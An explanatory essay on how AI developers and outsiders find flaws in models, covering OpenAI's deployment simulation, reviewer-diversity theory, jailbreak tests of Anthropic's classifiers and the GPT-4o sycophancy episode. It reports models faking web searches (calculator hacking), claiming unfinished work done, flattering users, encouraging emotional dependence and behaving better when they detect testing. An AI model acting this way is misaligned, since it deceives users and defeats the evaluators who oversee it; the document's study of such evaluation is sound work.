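Deployment simulation instead takes its prompts from real users. OpenAI replays a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations through the unreleased model, as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. For each kind already listed, an AI grader measures how often it occurs, and that rate is the forecast. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the resulting rates with the forecast.

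The study used conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. It covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour, of which eleven concerned harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as hate speech and encouraging a user to become emotionally dependent on the model. The other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as the model claiming to have finished a task it had not done. The researchers used only chats from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts, employees and conversations with attached files.

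Models can often tell when someone is testing them, and may then behave better than usual. Realistic conversations also help with this problem, which more test questions would not solve. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, the model labelled about 99% to 100% of those from standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

OpenAI describes its forecasts for GPT-5.4 as pre-registered, meaning that the researchers filed them before they knew the results. Williams and colleagues report that they filed a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, then improved the simulation and filed a revised set on 20 April, after the release. They did not look at the real rates until the next day, so they made the revised forecasts without knowing the results. The forecasts for the earlier models were entirely retrospective.

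The median error was a factor of 1.5, but individual forecasts varied widely in accuracy. The table shows some of the better and worse forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Measured rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Measured rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
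| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while seeming to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI compared the simulation with one of its standard tests, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. This test covered nine of the 20 behaviours. Over three launches, the frequency of one of these nine changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them and the standard test in seven. Both used real prompts, so the simulation probably did better because its prompts were a representative sample rather than ones chosen for having caused misbehaviour.

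The simulation did less well against a much simpler method, which was to assume that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation came closer to the actual rate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. The simpler method was hard to beat because many of the rates had barely changed. Where a rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer in eight cases out of 11. It is most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

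Its advantage over the standard test in predicting GPT-5.4's exact rates is less certain. It was closer for six of the nine behaviours, with a *p*-value of 0.047, just under the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the researchers corrected errors in their analysis after seeing the results, and they say this comparison should not count as confirmatory. The forecasts they filed before the release did not significantly beat either alternative.

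Williams and colleagues trace most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, especially in the software they used to generate replies. When they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4, the rates should have matched the real ones, but some were far off. They estimate that with a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. If they are right, a company can fix much of the remaining error through better engineering, without outside help.

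Better engineering won't reveal very rare behaviours. A behaviour at the method's lower limit, about one in 200,000 messages, has about a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of that size, but would still occur about 5,000 times in a billion messages.

### Calculator hacking

The last row of the table shows what OpenAI calls calculator hacking. GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, sometimes used its web browser tool to do arithmetic and presented this to the user as a search. OpenAI classifies this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn credit in training without doing what its developers wanted. Calculator hacking is the only new kind of misalignment OpenAI identified in the ChatGPT conversations it studied.

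The simulation did not catch calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out. The researchers later simulated that release using older conversations, and found that their automated audit would have brought the behaviour to their attention. This is weaker evidence than catching it before release, because the researchers already knew about the behaviour, even if the audit did not use that knowledge. It also covers only one behaviour, and a fairly common one. Even once they were tracking it, their forecast of its rate in GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. Assuming the same rate as GPT-5.2 would have been much closer.

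OpenAI says the method has revealed gaps in its standard tests and influenced release decisions, but gives no example of the method finding a new kind of flaw before a release. The method did detect changes in known behaviours. In replayed coding sessions from OpenAI's own staff, for example, GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. The audit of real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new kind of misbehaviour that the method could have caught before release.

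Even with these limits, calculator hacking is the best evidence for the view that scale matters most. OpenAI identified the behaviour in its own data and judged it by its own standards, without needing an independent reviewer to point out that a model should not pretend to search the web. Users had a huge variety of ordinary conversations, some of which triggered the flaw, but they did not have to recognise it. In the formula, users supplied *n* and a realistic *p*, and OpenAI supplied *q*.

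OpenAI was probably better than its users at recognising this flaw. A user who saw a correct sum and a sign that the model had searched the web would have had little reason to complain. OpenAI's graders could read the model's private reasoning, which the public can't see. The case for independence depends on outsiders being more likely to recognise a flaw, but access to internal records may matter more than a fresh perspective when a model hides what it is doing.

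### Who decides what counts as misbehaviour

One objection is that OpenAI wrote the list of 20 behaviours, the grading instructions and the audit rules, and that the grader, GPT-5 Thinking, was also an OpenAI model. If OpenAI did not consider something a flaw, the grader would not count it, even if the company replayed ten times as many conversations.

Defenders of the method can reply that it did not depend only on the list. The audit was open-ended, and it picked out calculator hacking, a behaviour that nobody had yet written down. This is a good answer to the charge that the company could find only what it had already thought of, because no one had to predict the behaviour for the audit to flag it as suspicious.

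Although the audit's search for new forms of misaligned behaviour was open-ended, it was not independent, because OpenAI's idea of misalignment shaped what the audit would report. Pretending to search is plainly deceptive, so almost any reviewer would have objected after seeing the records. A habit that users enjoyed and staff considered good service would be a harder test, but the study contains no such case.

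Williams and colleagues also had to assume that the audit was very reliable. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new misaligned behaviour at a rate above about 0.003%, or about 20 times in their sample of 700,000 conversations. The audit found none, but this supports the prediction only if the audit would have detected any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times. The researchers acknowledge that calculator hacking provides only limited evidence that it would have.

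The accuracy of the forecasts doesn't settle the matter either, because OpenAI used the same graders before and after release. If a grader misses half the cases of some misbehaviour in both the simulation and the real conversations, the forecast can match the later measurement perfectly while the true rate is twice as high. A median error of 1.5 therefore shows that OpenAI can predict what its graders will find, but it can't reveal misbehaviour that the graders miss both times.

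OpenAI could test for such blind spots by giving outside reviewers a sample of the replayed conversations that its audit had passed as clean, along with the model's private reasoning. If the reviewers found a new kind of misbehaviour, the audit must have missed it for some reason other than a lack of examples.

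## More reviewers or different reviewers

If a company's reviewers overlook a flaw, the company can add more reviewers like them or bring in different ones. The scale and independence views differ on which would help more.

Software engineers worked out much of the relevant mathematics in the 1980s while studying N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer takes the majority answer from all the versions. They hoped the teams would make different mistakes, so that two correct versions would outvote a faulty third (The Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming?*, 2026). If each version failed once in a thousand uses and the failures were independent, any two would fail together only once in a million.

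### Why similar reviewers miss the same flaws

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why versions of a program can still tend to fail on the same inputs even if their programmers never speak to each other. Some inputs are harder to handle than others. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably a hard one, so another version is more likely to fail on it too.

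Clustered failures can greatly increase the number of versions needed. In one of their invented examples, no input makes more than 10% of programmers' versions fail, and about 99% of inputs cause no failures. Five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion if failures were independent, but it takes 17 because the failures cluster on the hard inputs.

*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applied the same reasoning to people looking for faults in a single program. If a typical staff reviewer misses a particular flaw with probability *m*, two who work separately will both miss it with probability *m*². The average of *m*² over all flaws equals the square of the average miss rate plus the variance of the miss rates. A variance can't be negative, so two similar reviewers never do better than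 independence predicts, and they do equally well only if every flaw is equally hard to spot.

Reviewers who work in different ways can do better. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programmers who use different methods. For two reviewers, A and B, the result is:

chance that both miss a flaw = (A's average miss rate × B's average miss rate) + covariance of their miss rates across flaws

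The covariance is positive if flaws that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. A pair with a negative covariance misses fewer flaws than it would if A and B missed flaws independently.

### A worked example

Suppose staff miss half of all flaws 10% of the time and the other half 90% of the time. Suppose also that every reviewer comes across every flaw, so only their ability to recognise flaws matters.

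One staff reviewer misses 50% of flaws on average. If two reviewers missed flaws independently, they would both miss 25%. But each misses 10% of the easy half and 90% of the hard half. These rates are 40 percentage points below and above the average, so the covariance is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the pair misses 25% + 16% = 41%. Ten staff reviewers all miss about 17% of flaws, compared with 0.1% if they missed flaws independently.

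Suppose an outsider has the opposite strengths, missing 90% of the flaws that staff find easy and 10% of those they find hard. The covariance becomes −0.16, so one staff member and one outsider together miss 25% − 16% = 9% of the flaws. The company would need 17 staff to miss fewer than that pair.

This outsider is no better than the staff on average, but even a much worse one could be useful. Someone who caught a fifth of the flaws the staff find hard to catch and none of the easy ones would miss 90% overall, but would help the first staff member exactly as much as a second one would. If the outsider caught any fewer, the company would do better to add another employee. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) similarly warns that a second version of a program can be very different from the first and still be too unreliable to help.

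The order of review also affects how skilled each reviewer appears. After one staff member has checked the model, nine in ten of the remaining flaws are from the half that staff find hard. A second staff member would catch 18% of what is left, while the outsider would catch 82%. Outsiders who examine a model after its developer has tested it can therefore seem far more perceptive than the staff even if they are no better on average, and staff would have the same advantage if they went second.

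All these figures are for a company that acts as soon as one reviewer spots a flaw. If it acts only when most reviewers agree, extra staff may add nothing. Three staff who decide by majority would still miss 50% of flaws, because two of them would outvote the one who noticed a hard flaw about as often as two would make up for the one who overlooked an easy flaw.

### Unlikely to notice, or unable to notice

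A company with thousands of employees can easily find 17 reviewers. The example supports independence only if the company is small or the hard flaws are much harder for its staff. The table shows the share of flaws a team of staff would miss if they still missed 10% of the easy half but a larger share of the hard half.

| Staff miss rate on the hard half | 1 reviewer | 10 reviewers | 100 reviewers | Staff needed to miss less than 9% |
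|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 17% | 0.001% | 17 |
| 99% | 55% | 45% | 18% | 171 |
| 99.9% | 55% | 50% | 45% | About 1,700 |
| 100% | 55% | 50% | 50% | No number is enough |

A large enough team will catch a flaw if each member has even a small chance of noticing it, but if they have no chance, a team of any size will miss at least half of the flaws. The dispute therefore depends on whether a blind spot makes a flaw unlikely to be noticed or impossible to notice. A large company can add reviewers if noticing the flaw is only unlikely, but it needs a different kind of reviewer if noticing it is impossible.

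An AI grader that reads a million conversations still counts as one reviewer in this model, because it applies the same judgement to all of them. A company could run many graders cheaply, but if they all use the same AI model and instructions, they may be closer to copies than to separate reviewers. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini point out that copying a program gives no guarantee against its design faults, because every copy contains them. Different prompts or AI models would make the graders less alike, but the theory doesn't specify by how much.

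### Programs that failed together

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of whether people make independent mistakes. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the work and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran a million more tests on each program and compared its answers with those of a reference program that had already been run on several million tests.

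The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in about 1% of tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, while independent failures would have produced only about 126 such cases. In two tests, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. The programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, which is true if the angle they form is zero or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the second possibility. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that unusual mistakes are easier to catch in testing, so the common ones remain.

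These results suggest that working for a different organisation may not be enough to give a reviewer a fresh perspective. In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, every shared fault affected programs from both universities. The two groups of students had different teachers and no contact with each other, but they still made the same mistakes. Outside evaluators with much the same training as a company's staff could also share their blind spots.

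There is also some support here for adding similar reviewers. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report that groups of three programs that used the majority answer were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. This benefit was large, though smaller than if the programs had failed independently, and some groups did worse than some single programs.

No test caused all 27 programs to fail, which might suggest that the shared blind spots were hard but not impossible to avoid. However, the experiment could not have revealed a mistake that all 27 programs shared with the reference program, though Knight and Leveson thought such a mistake very unlikely. An AI company has the same problem if it judges its reviewers by whether they agree with its own experts. It may have less reason for confidence, since nobody has a complete list of a model's flaws to check the reviewers' findings against.

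### Checkers and testers

A study of railway signalling software is closer to this question because its participants reviewed programs instead of writing them. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues used its data to compare people who read the code with people who ran tests on it. The researchers recruited 88 computer science students and trained half for each task. After some exclusions, 27 readers and 36 testers looked for eight faults that the researchers had planted in each of two programs.

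The checkers missed 43% of the faults on average and the testers missed 48%, but they missed different ones. Testers missed one fault 94% of the time, while checkers missed it only 15% of the time. Checkers missed another 81% of the time, compared with 28% for testers. From these individual miss rates, Littlewood and colleagues calculated how many faults pairs of reviewers would miss:

| Pair | Faults that both would miss |
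|---|---|
| Two testers | 30.6% |
| Two checkers | 24.4% |
| One checker and one tester | 18.9% |

The mixed pair did best even though the tester was slightly worse than the second checker. It also did a little better than the 20.6% that independence would predict. The covariance was negative for one program and slightly positive for the other, so even different methods did not always have opposite strengths.

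The mixed pair's advantage was much smaller than in the worked example. The same data imply that three checkers would miss about 16%, so the company could beat the mixed pair by hiring one more checker, rather than the 15 more needed in the worked example. Variety becomes more valuable as the team grows. Two checkers and a tester would miss about 10%, and it would take five checkers to beat them.

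In AI, adding more reviewers is probably a worse substitute for adding different ones than this experiment suggests. The researchers left out faults that only one of the methods could in principle detect. The students also differed only in their task and training. They had the same incentives and no employer to please, so the results show the value of using different methods. A company could get at least some of that value by training its own staff to work in different ways.

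### What newcomers add to a bug bounty

Software developers express the scale view with the saying "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", which the writer Eric Raymond coined to explain the success of Linux. In his longer version, a large enough group will include someone to whom the solution is obvious, so the argument relies on the group's variety as well as its size.

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) examines that saying using data from 35 public bug bounty programmes. It finds that a researcher's chance of finding another bug in the same programme falls quickly, and that higher rewards can do little to offset this. Companies therefore have an incentive to attract as many researchers as possible to widen the pool of expertise, while researchers have reason to move to new programmes, where easy bugs remain.

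This fits the idea that each person runs out of flaws they are good at finding, so newcomers add more than further effort from the same people. But returns would also fall if everyone had identical skills and the easy bugs were running out. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know whether a newcomer to an old programme finds more than an experienced participant who spends the same additional time on it.

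Bug hunters also differ greatly in how much they find. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bug Bounties Aren't Silver Bullet for Better Security* reports an argument that companies should hire security consultants instead of running bug bounties, because a small number of bounty hunters do most of the valuable work. It also notes that only 4–5% of bugs from the public programmes of Google, Facebook and GitHub qualified for payment. Marten Mickos, then chief executive of the bug bounty company HackerOne, disputed how representative the underlying study was. He agreed that the best hunters are "orders of magnitude more productive than newcomers", but said that many newcomers rise quickly.

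If a few experts find most of the bugs, a company would lose little by hiring only them. An open programme is still useful for finding those experts, especially if nobody would have picked them in advance. Companies have trouble deciding whether this is worth the time it takes to read all the other reports because, as *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (2021) observes, the benefits are hard to quantify.

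### An invited group and a public one

Anthropic ran two tests in which outsiders attacked the same kind of safeguard, called constitutional classifiers, which are filters that screen what users ask a model and what the model answers. They tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would get the model to answer a whole set of forbidden questions.

| | Invited test | Public test |
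|---|---|---|
| Active participants | 183 | 339 |
| Duration | About two months | About a week |
| Estimated total effort | Over 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| Outcome | Nobody found a universal jailbreak | Four people got past every question, one of them with a universal jailbreak |

Anthropic announced the results of the invited test in early 2025 and held the public one that February. At first sight, the two tests support opening a system to everyone. Both groups were outsiders, so employment at Anthropic can't explain the difference between them. The public group was almost twice as large and may have included people Anthropic would not have thought to invite.

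But the two groups attacked different versions of the system. The invited group faced an early version that refused many harmless requests and was expensive to run. The public faced a later version that Anthropic had made much less likely to refuse harmless requests, which may also have made it easier to get past. The public also had fewer questions to get through. A fair comparison would give both groups the same version, questions and rewards. The public group's success shows that a clean result from 183 invited people doesn't guarantee the same for a later version of the safeguard, but it doesn't show that the size of the group made the difference.

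Total effort rose by only about a quarter, so if the public group made a difference, that was probably because it brought in more people, or different people, rather than more hours of work.

### When a large public is varied enough

Defenders of scale can accept the theory's claims about similar reviewers and reply that the public is varied, with millions of users who have different jobs, languages and beliefs. A company that releases its model doesn't need to know which kind of outsider would notice a flaw, because that person is probably already a user.

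A small calculation shows how strong this reply can be. Suppose only 1% of the public can recognise a flaw, and those people do so 90% of the time they see it. Showing the flaw to about 330 random members of the public gives a 95% chance that at least one recognises it. A company that knew exactly whom to ask could have a 90% chance with one person, but would need about 255 random people for the same chance. Choosing the right reviewer is therefore very valuable to a company that can take only a few reviewers, but much less so to one with millions of users.

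Researchers can measure how varied a self-selected crowd is. *A Large-Scale Comparative Study of Beta Testers and Regular Users* did so for ESET, a security software company that lets anyone try its products before release. The study used 87,896 records from these testers and 536,275 from regular users, collected in 2015 and 2016.

The testers were somewhat younger than regular users, more often male, and more often IT technicians. They also came from noticeably different countries. But almost every kind of regular user had a counterpart among the testers. Only 52 regular users had a combination of hardware and operating system that no tester had. The researchers also divided people into 42 groups by age, gender and education, and only two groups, both of women aged 71 to 80, had no testers.

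This supports the scale view, because a crowd can find a flaw without matching the makeup of the user base. If the people who would notice the flaw are a tenth as common among testers as among users, the company needs ten times as many testers. It has a serious problem only if the testers include none of these people. The study concludes that ESET's policy of accepting everyone worked well enough for a large international company, but would probably give a smaller company an unrepresentative group of testers.

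It did not examine which flaws the two groups found, though, and people of the same age with the same computer may still think very differently. Fewer than one in twelve people answered any of the questions about themselves. The data also came only from the English version of the software, so they can't show how well the testers represented customers who prefer another language.

*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) provides evidence about what a varied public notices. It examines cases in which ordinary users discovered harmful behaviour while using a product, including behaviour that formal audits can miss. In 2020, for example, Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic photo cropping seemed to favour white faces over Black ones, and others tested it with their own photographs. Twitter had checked the tool for racial bias before launching it and found none.

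Shen and colleagues argue that users' experiences and cultural backgrounds help them notice such problems. But they chose cases in which users had found a harm, so their study can't show how often users overlook one. These cases, like other flaws found after a release, also can't show whether the problems were found because the users were varied or because there were many of them.

They do suggest when the scale view's reply is likely to hold. A person whose face keeps disappearing from photographs is more likely to meet the flaw and to recognise it. The same is true of someone who speaks a language that a model handles badly. When the public using a model is large, people who are well placed to find flaws like these will come across them without anyone having to organise it.

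Other flaws affect the people least able to notice them. Someone who asks a chatbot for legal advice because they can't afford a lawyer may have no way to tell that the advice is wrong. A lawyer would see the mistake at once but has no reason to ask the question. Thousands of lawyers may use the model, and the public as a whole may be very varied, but that won't help unless one of those lawyers sees the answer.

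## Flaws that ordinary users noticed first

A public release combines independence with scale, but the details of a case can sometimes show which of the two mattered. In the best-known case, staff had already seen the flaw, so nobody needed the public to discover it. An earlier group of outsiders had also used the model without objecting, so being an outsider was not enough.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

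In spring 2025, OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Reward signals score a model's answers during training so that it learns to give more answers like the high-scoring ones. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI later concluded that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

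*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how OpenAI chose among the many versions of the update that its engineers made. The company picked the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, then tried those on some of its users. The clear winner was a version that staff called HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day.

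The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH before the public did and thought it felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees told the newspaper that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI, however, says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing before the release, though some testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

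OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have settled the matter, even though its published principles discouraged the behaviour and Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. The company had to choose between its testers' impressions and the results of the user trial, and it went with the trial.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. That day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. He also agreed with a user who complained that it had been "feeling very yes-man like lately", according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.’ Here’s why* (2025).

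Over the weekend, OpenAI monitored early use while people posted examples online. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT said the idea had potential. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) mentions a screenshot in which ChatGPT appeared to tell a user it was proud of them for coming off their medication.

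On Sunday, Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying". Late that night, OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it thanked the people who had spoken up, and it published a fuller explanation on 2 May.

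Users had probably been complaining about this flaw for longer than the three days it seemed to take the public to catch it. The user who wrote "lately" did so on the day the release finished, so the complaint was probably about the previous version too. Al-Sibai, in *Sam Altman Admits That New OpenAI Updates Made ChatGPT’s Personality Insufferable*, reports weeks of complaints before Altman's post. The previous version, GG, dated from late March, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count it among the sycophantic ones. The outcry led OpenAI to replace the extreme version within days, but only with this milder one, because going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

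### Why the trial users raised no alarm

This episode can be read as support for either view. On the independence view, a company that cared about usage overrode its own testers, and people it didn't control forced it to reconsider. On the scale view, the update passed every formal check and failed only when hundreds of millions of people could use it. But the testers had noticed the problem, so no shared blind spot hid it from them, and they didn't need millions of conversations to find it.

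The trial users fit neither view well. They were outsiders with no reason to protect OpenAI, and they were using the same flattering model, yet their ratings favoured it. They could rate an answer thumbs up or down, choose between two answers, or come back the next day. None of these let them say that they found an answer pleasant but thought a model that praises everything is useless.

An average rating is also rather like the majority vote in the last section, where extra reviewers added nothing. If 98 users in 100 enjoy the flattery and two find it absurd, the average goes up. A trial a hundred times larger would only have made OpenAI more confident in the same wrong conclusion. After the release, the people who found the flattery absurd could post what they had seen, and others could try it themselves. Some typed foolish prompts to see whether ChatGPT would praise them, which is close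 to amateur red teaming.

OpenAI also relied partly on thumbs-up ratings both to train the update and to judge it in the trial. Flattery that earned a high reward in training was therefore likely to do well in the trial too.

Being able to complain in words therefore seems to have mattered more than the number of users. The comparison isn't clean, because the public was also far larger and more varied than the trial group, whose size OpenAI has not published. The company's planned optional "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would give direct feedback before some releases, may provide a better test. If a small alpha group objected to an update that did well on ratings, the size of the earlier trial could not have been the main problem.

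### Anthropic's degraded answers

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three faults in the systems that run the models, rather than to the models' training.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some short requests went to servers set up for very long ones | 5 August | Worse answers from Sonnet 4 | From 4 September |
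| Wrong settings on some servers | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| A faulty shortcut for choosing the next word | 25–26 August | The likeliest word sometimes dropped out of consideration | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

At first, Anthropic could not tell these complaints from the ones it always receives. The routing fault affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. By then the complaints had become frequent enough for Anthropic to investigate. Anthropic announced on 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, that it had found the causes, according to its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

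A tester who sent about 370 requests, each with a 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, would have had a 95% chance of encountering the flaw. Recognising it was harder, because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, and Anthropic says its own evaluations were too noisy to show the decline that users reported.

An average can hide such a fault. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Claude normally fails 20% of tasks but fails 40% when a request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are affected, the overall failure rate rises to only 20.16%. An evaluation would need roughly 240,000 tasks to distinguish that rise from chance. But the routing tended to send the same user to the same wrong server repeatedly. A user in that position who gave Claude 50 tasks would see about 20 failures instead of 10, which is easy to notice.

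Users were therefore better placed than the evaluations to detect the problem, though their independence mattered little. Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to find a fault that annoyed its customers. It also stored the affected conversations, but its privacy rules limit when engineers may read them, especially if the user hasn't submitted them as feedback. Users who reported specific examples gave engineers material they could read, which helped them separate the three faults. Reports about Opus 3 led Anthropic to remove the third fault from that model as well.

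The scale view explains this case better than it explains the GPT-4o case. The faults differed between models and types of hardware, so only a wide range of real use covered them all. Anthropic has since said it will run quality tests continuously on the systems its customers use. If those tests work, it may catch the next such fault without waiting for complaints, though it still asks users to send them.

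### Users in distress

People took longer to notice more serious harm from ChatGPT's flattery. In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was shedding light on the mysteries of the universe. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe these emails as one of the first signs of trouble. But the senders were not complaining, and people whose delusions a chatbot encourages may be among its most satisfied users.

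OpenAI already had an enormous number of conversations in its records. Its investigators searched them for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. So in the formula for discovery, *n* was huge, but the company's own *q* for these problems was close to zero.

Relatives and reporters noticed many of the problems. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, had talked to ChatGPT about suicide before he took his own life. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and the company then acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

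Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, found a related danger around 2020, well before ChatGPT existed. She asked the company's technology a handful of targeted questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She later said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users were affected in October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. The last column of the table applies those estimates to ChatGPT’s 800 million weekly users at the time.

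| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Number of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, and the figures are uncertain because such conversations are rare. If a detector caught every message showing signs of psychosis or mania but wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the others, about half its flags would be false. The figures count people in distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them, and many may have been ill before they used it. But mental health professionals told the New York Times that OpenAI might be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking.

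Heavier use by engineers would probably not reveal these harms. At OpenAI's rate, a company with 5,000 employees might have three or four who showed signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, if they used the model as the public does. But employees use it mostly for work, and few would confide in a chatbot if their employer could read the conversation.

The harm may also build up over weeks. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month and found that, on average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't prove ChatGPT caused those outcomes, because lonely people may use it more. Even deployment simulation would miss part of this process, since it replaces only the last reply in a conversation and can't show how weeks of flattery would change what the user says next.

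Once developers know about the problem, they can study it without putting vulnerable people at risk. OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians and built a set of over 1,000 difficult mental health conversations. The updated version of GPT-5 gave the desired kind of answer in 92% of them, up from 27% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because models were likely to fail, so neither figure shows how often the models fail in ordinary use. The clinicians themselves agreed only 71% to 77% of the time about which answers were acceptable. OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models.

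### What has appeared since

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million in February, but gave no new estimates of how many were in distress. The company has focused on better tests. In September, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presented a public test made with more than 80 licensed experts. It covers everyday problems as well as crises, because most earlier tests focused on emergencies.

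General medical tests can leave out almost all of the people most at risk. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) examined HealthBench, OpenAI's earlier set of 5,000 health conversations, and identified 332 about mental health. Of those, about three (0.9%) concerned psychosis and about 15 (4.5%) concerned a suicidal crisis. A model could handle all three psychosis cases badly without visibly changing its overall score.

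In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, published an independent test that simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but still sometimes struggled with less clear-cut requests, such as creative writing or roleplay about suicide. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about how people use their chatbots for mental health support, which it used to make its simulated users more realistic. The test therefore combined the companies' knowledge of a vast number of real conversations with the independence of an outsider that designed the test and judged the answers.

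OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which relays an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report, counts at least 13 lawsuits alleging that the model caused harm. It cautions that the reported associations don't establish that ChatGPT caused each incident.

### Goblins

A much less harmful flaw shows more clearly how users and staff can find a problem together. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had started to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI then checked for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word "goblin". They found that its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch.

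Users had complained about something broader, and an employee responded by searching for a particular word. OpenAI did not find the result especially alarming. With GPT-5.4, in March 2026, staff and users noticed many more mentions of creatures. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports that some people said "goblin" now came up in "almost every conversation".

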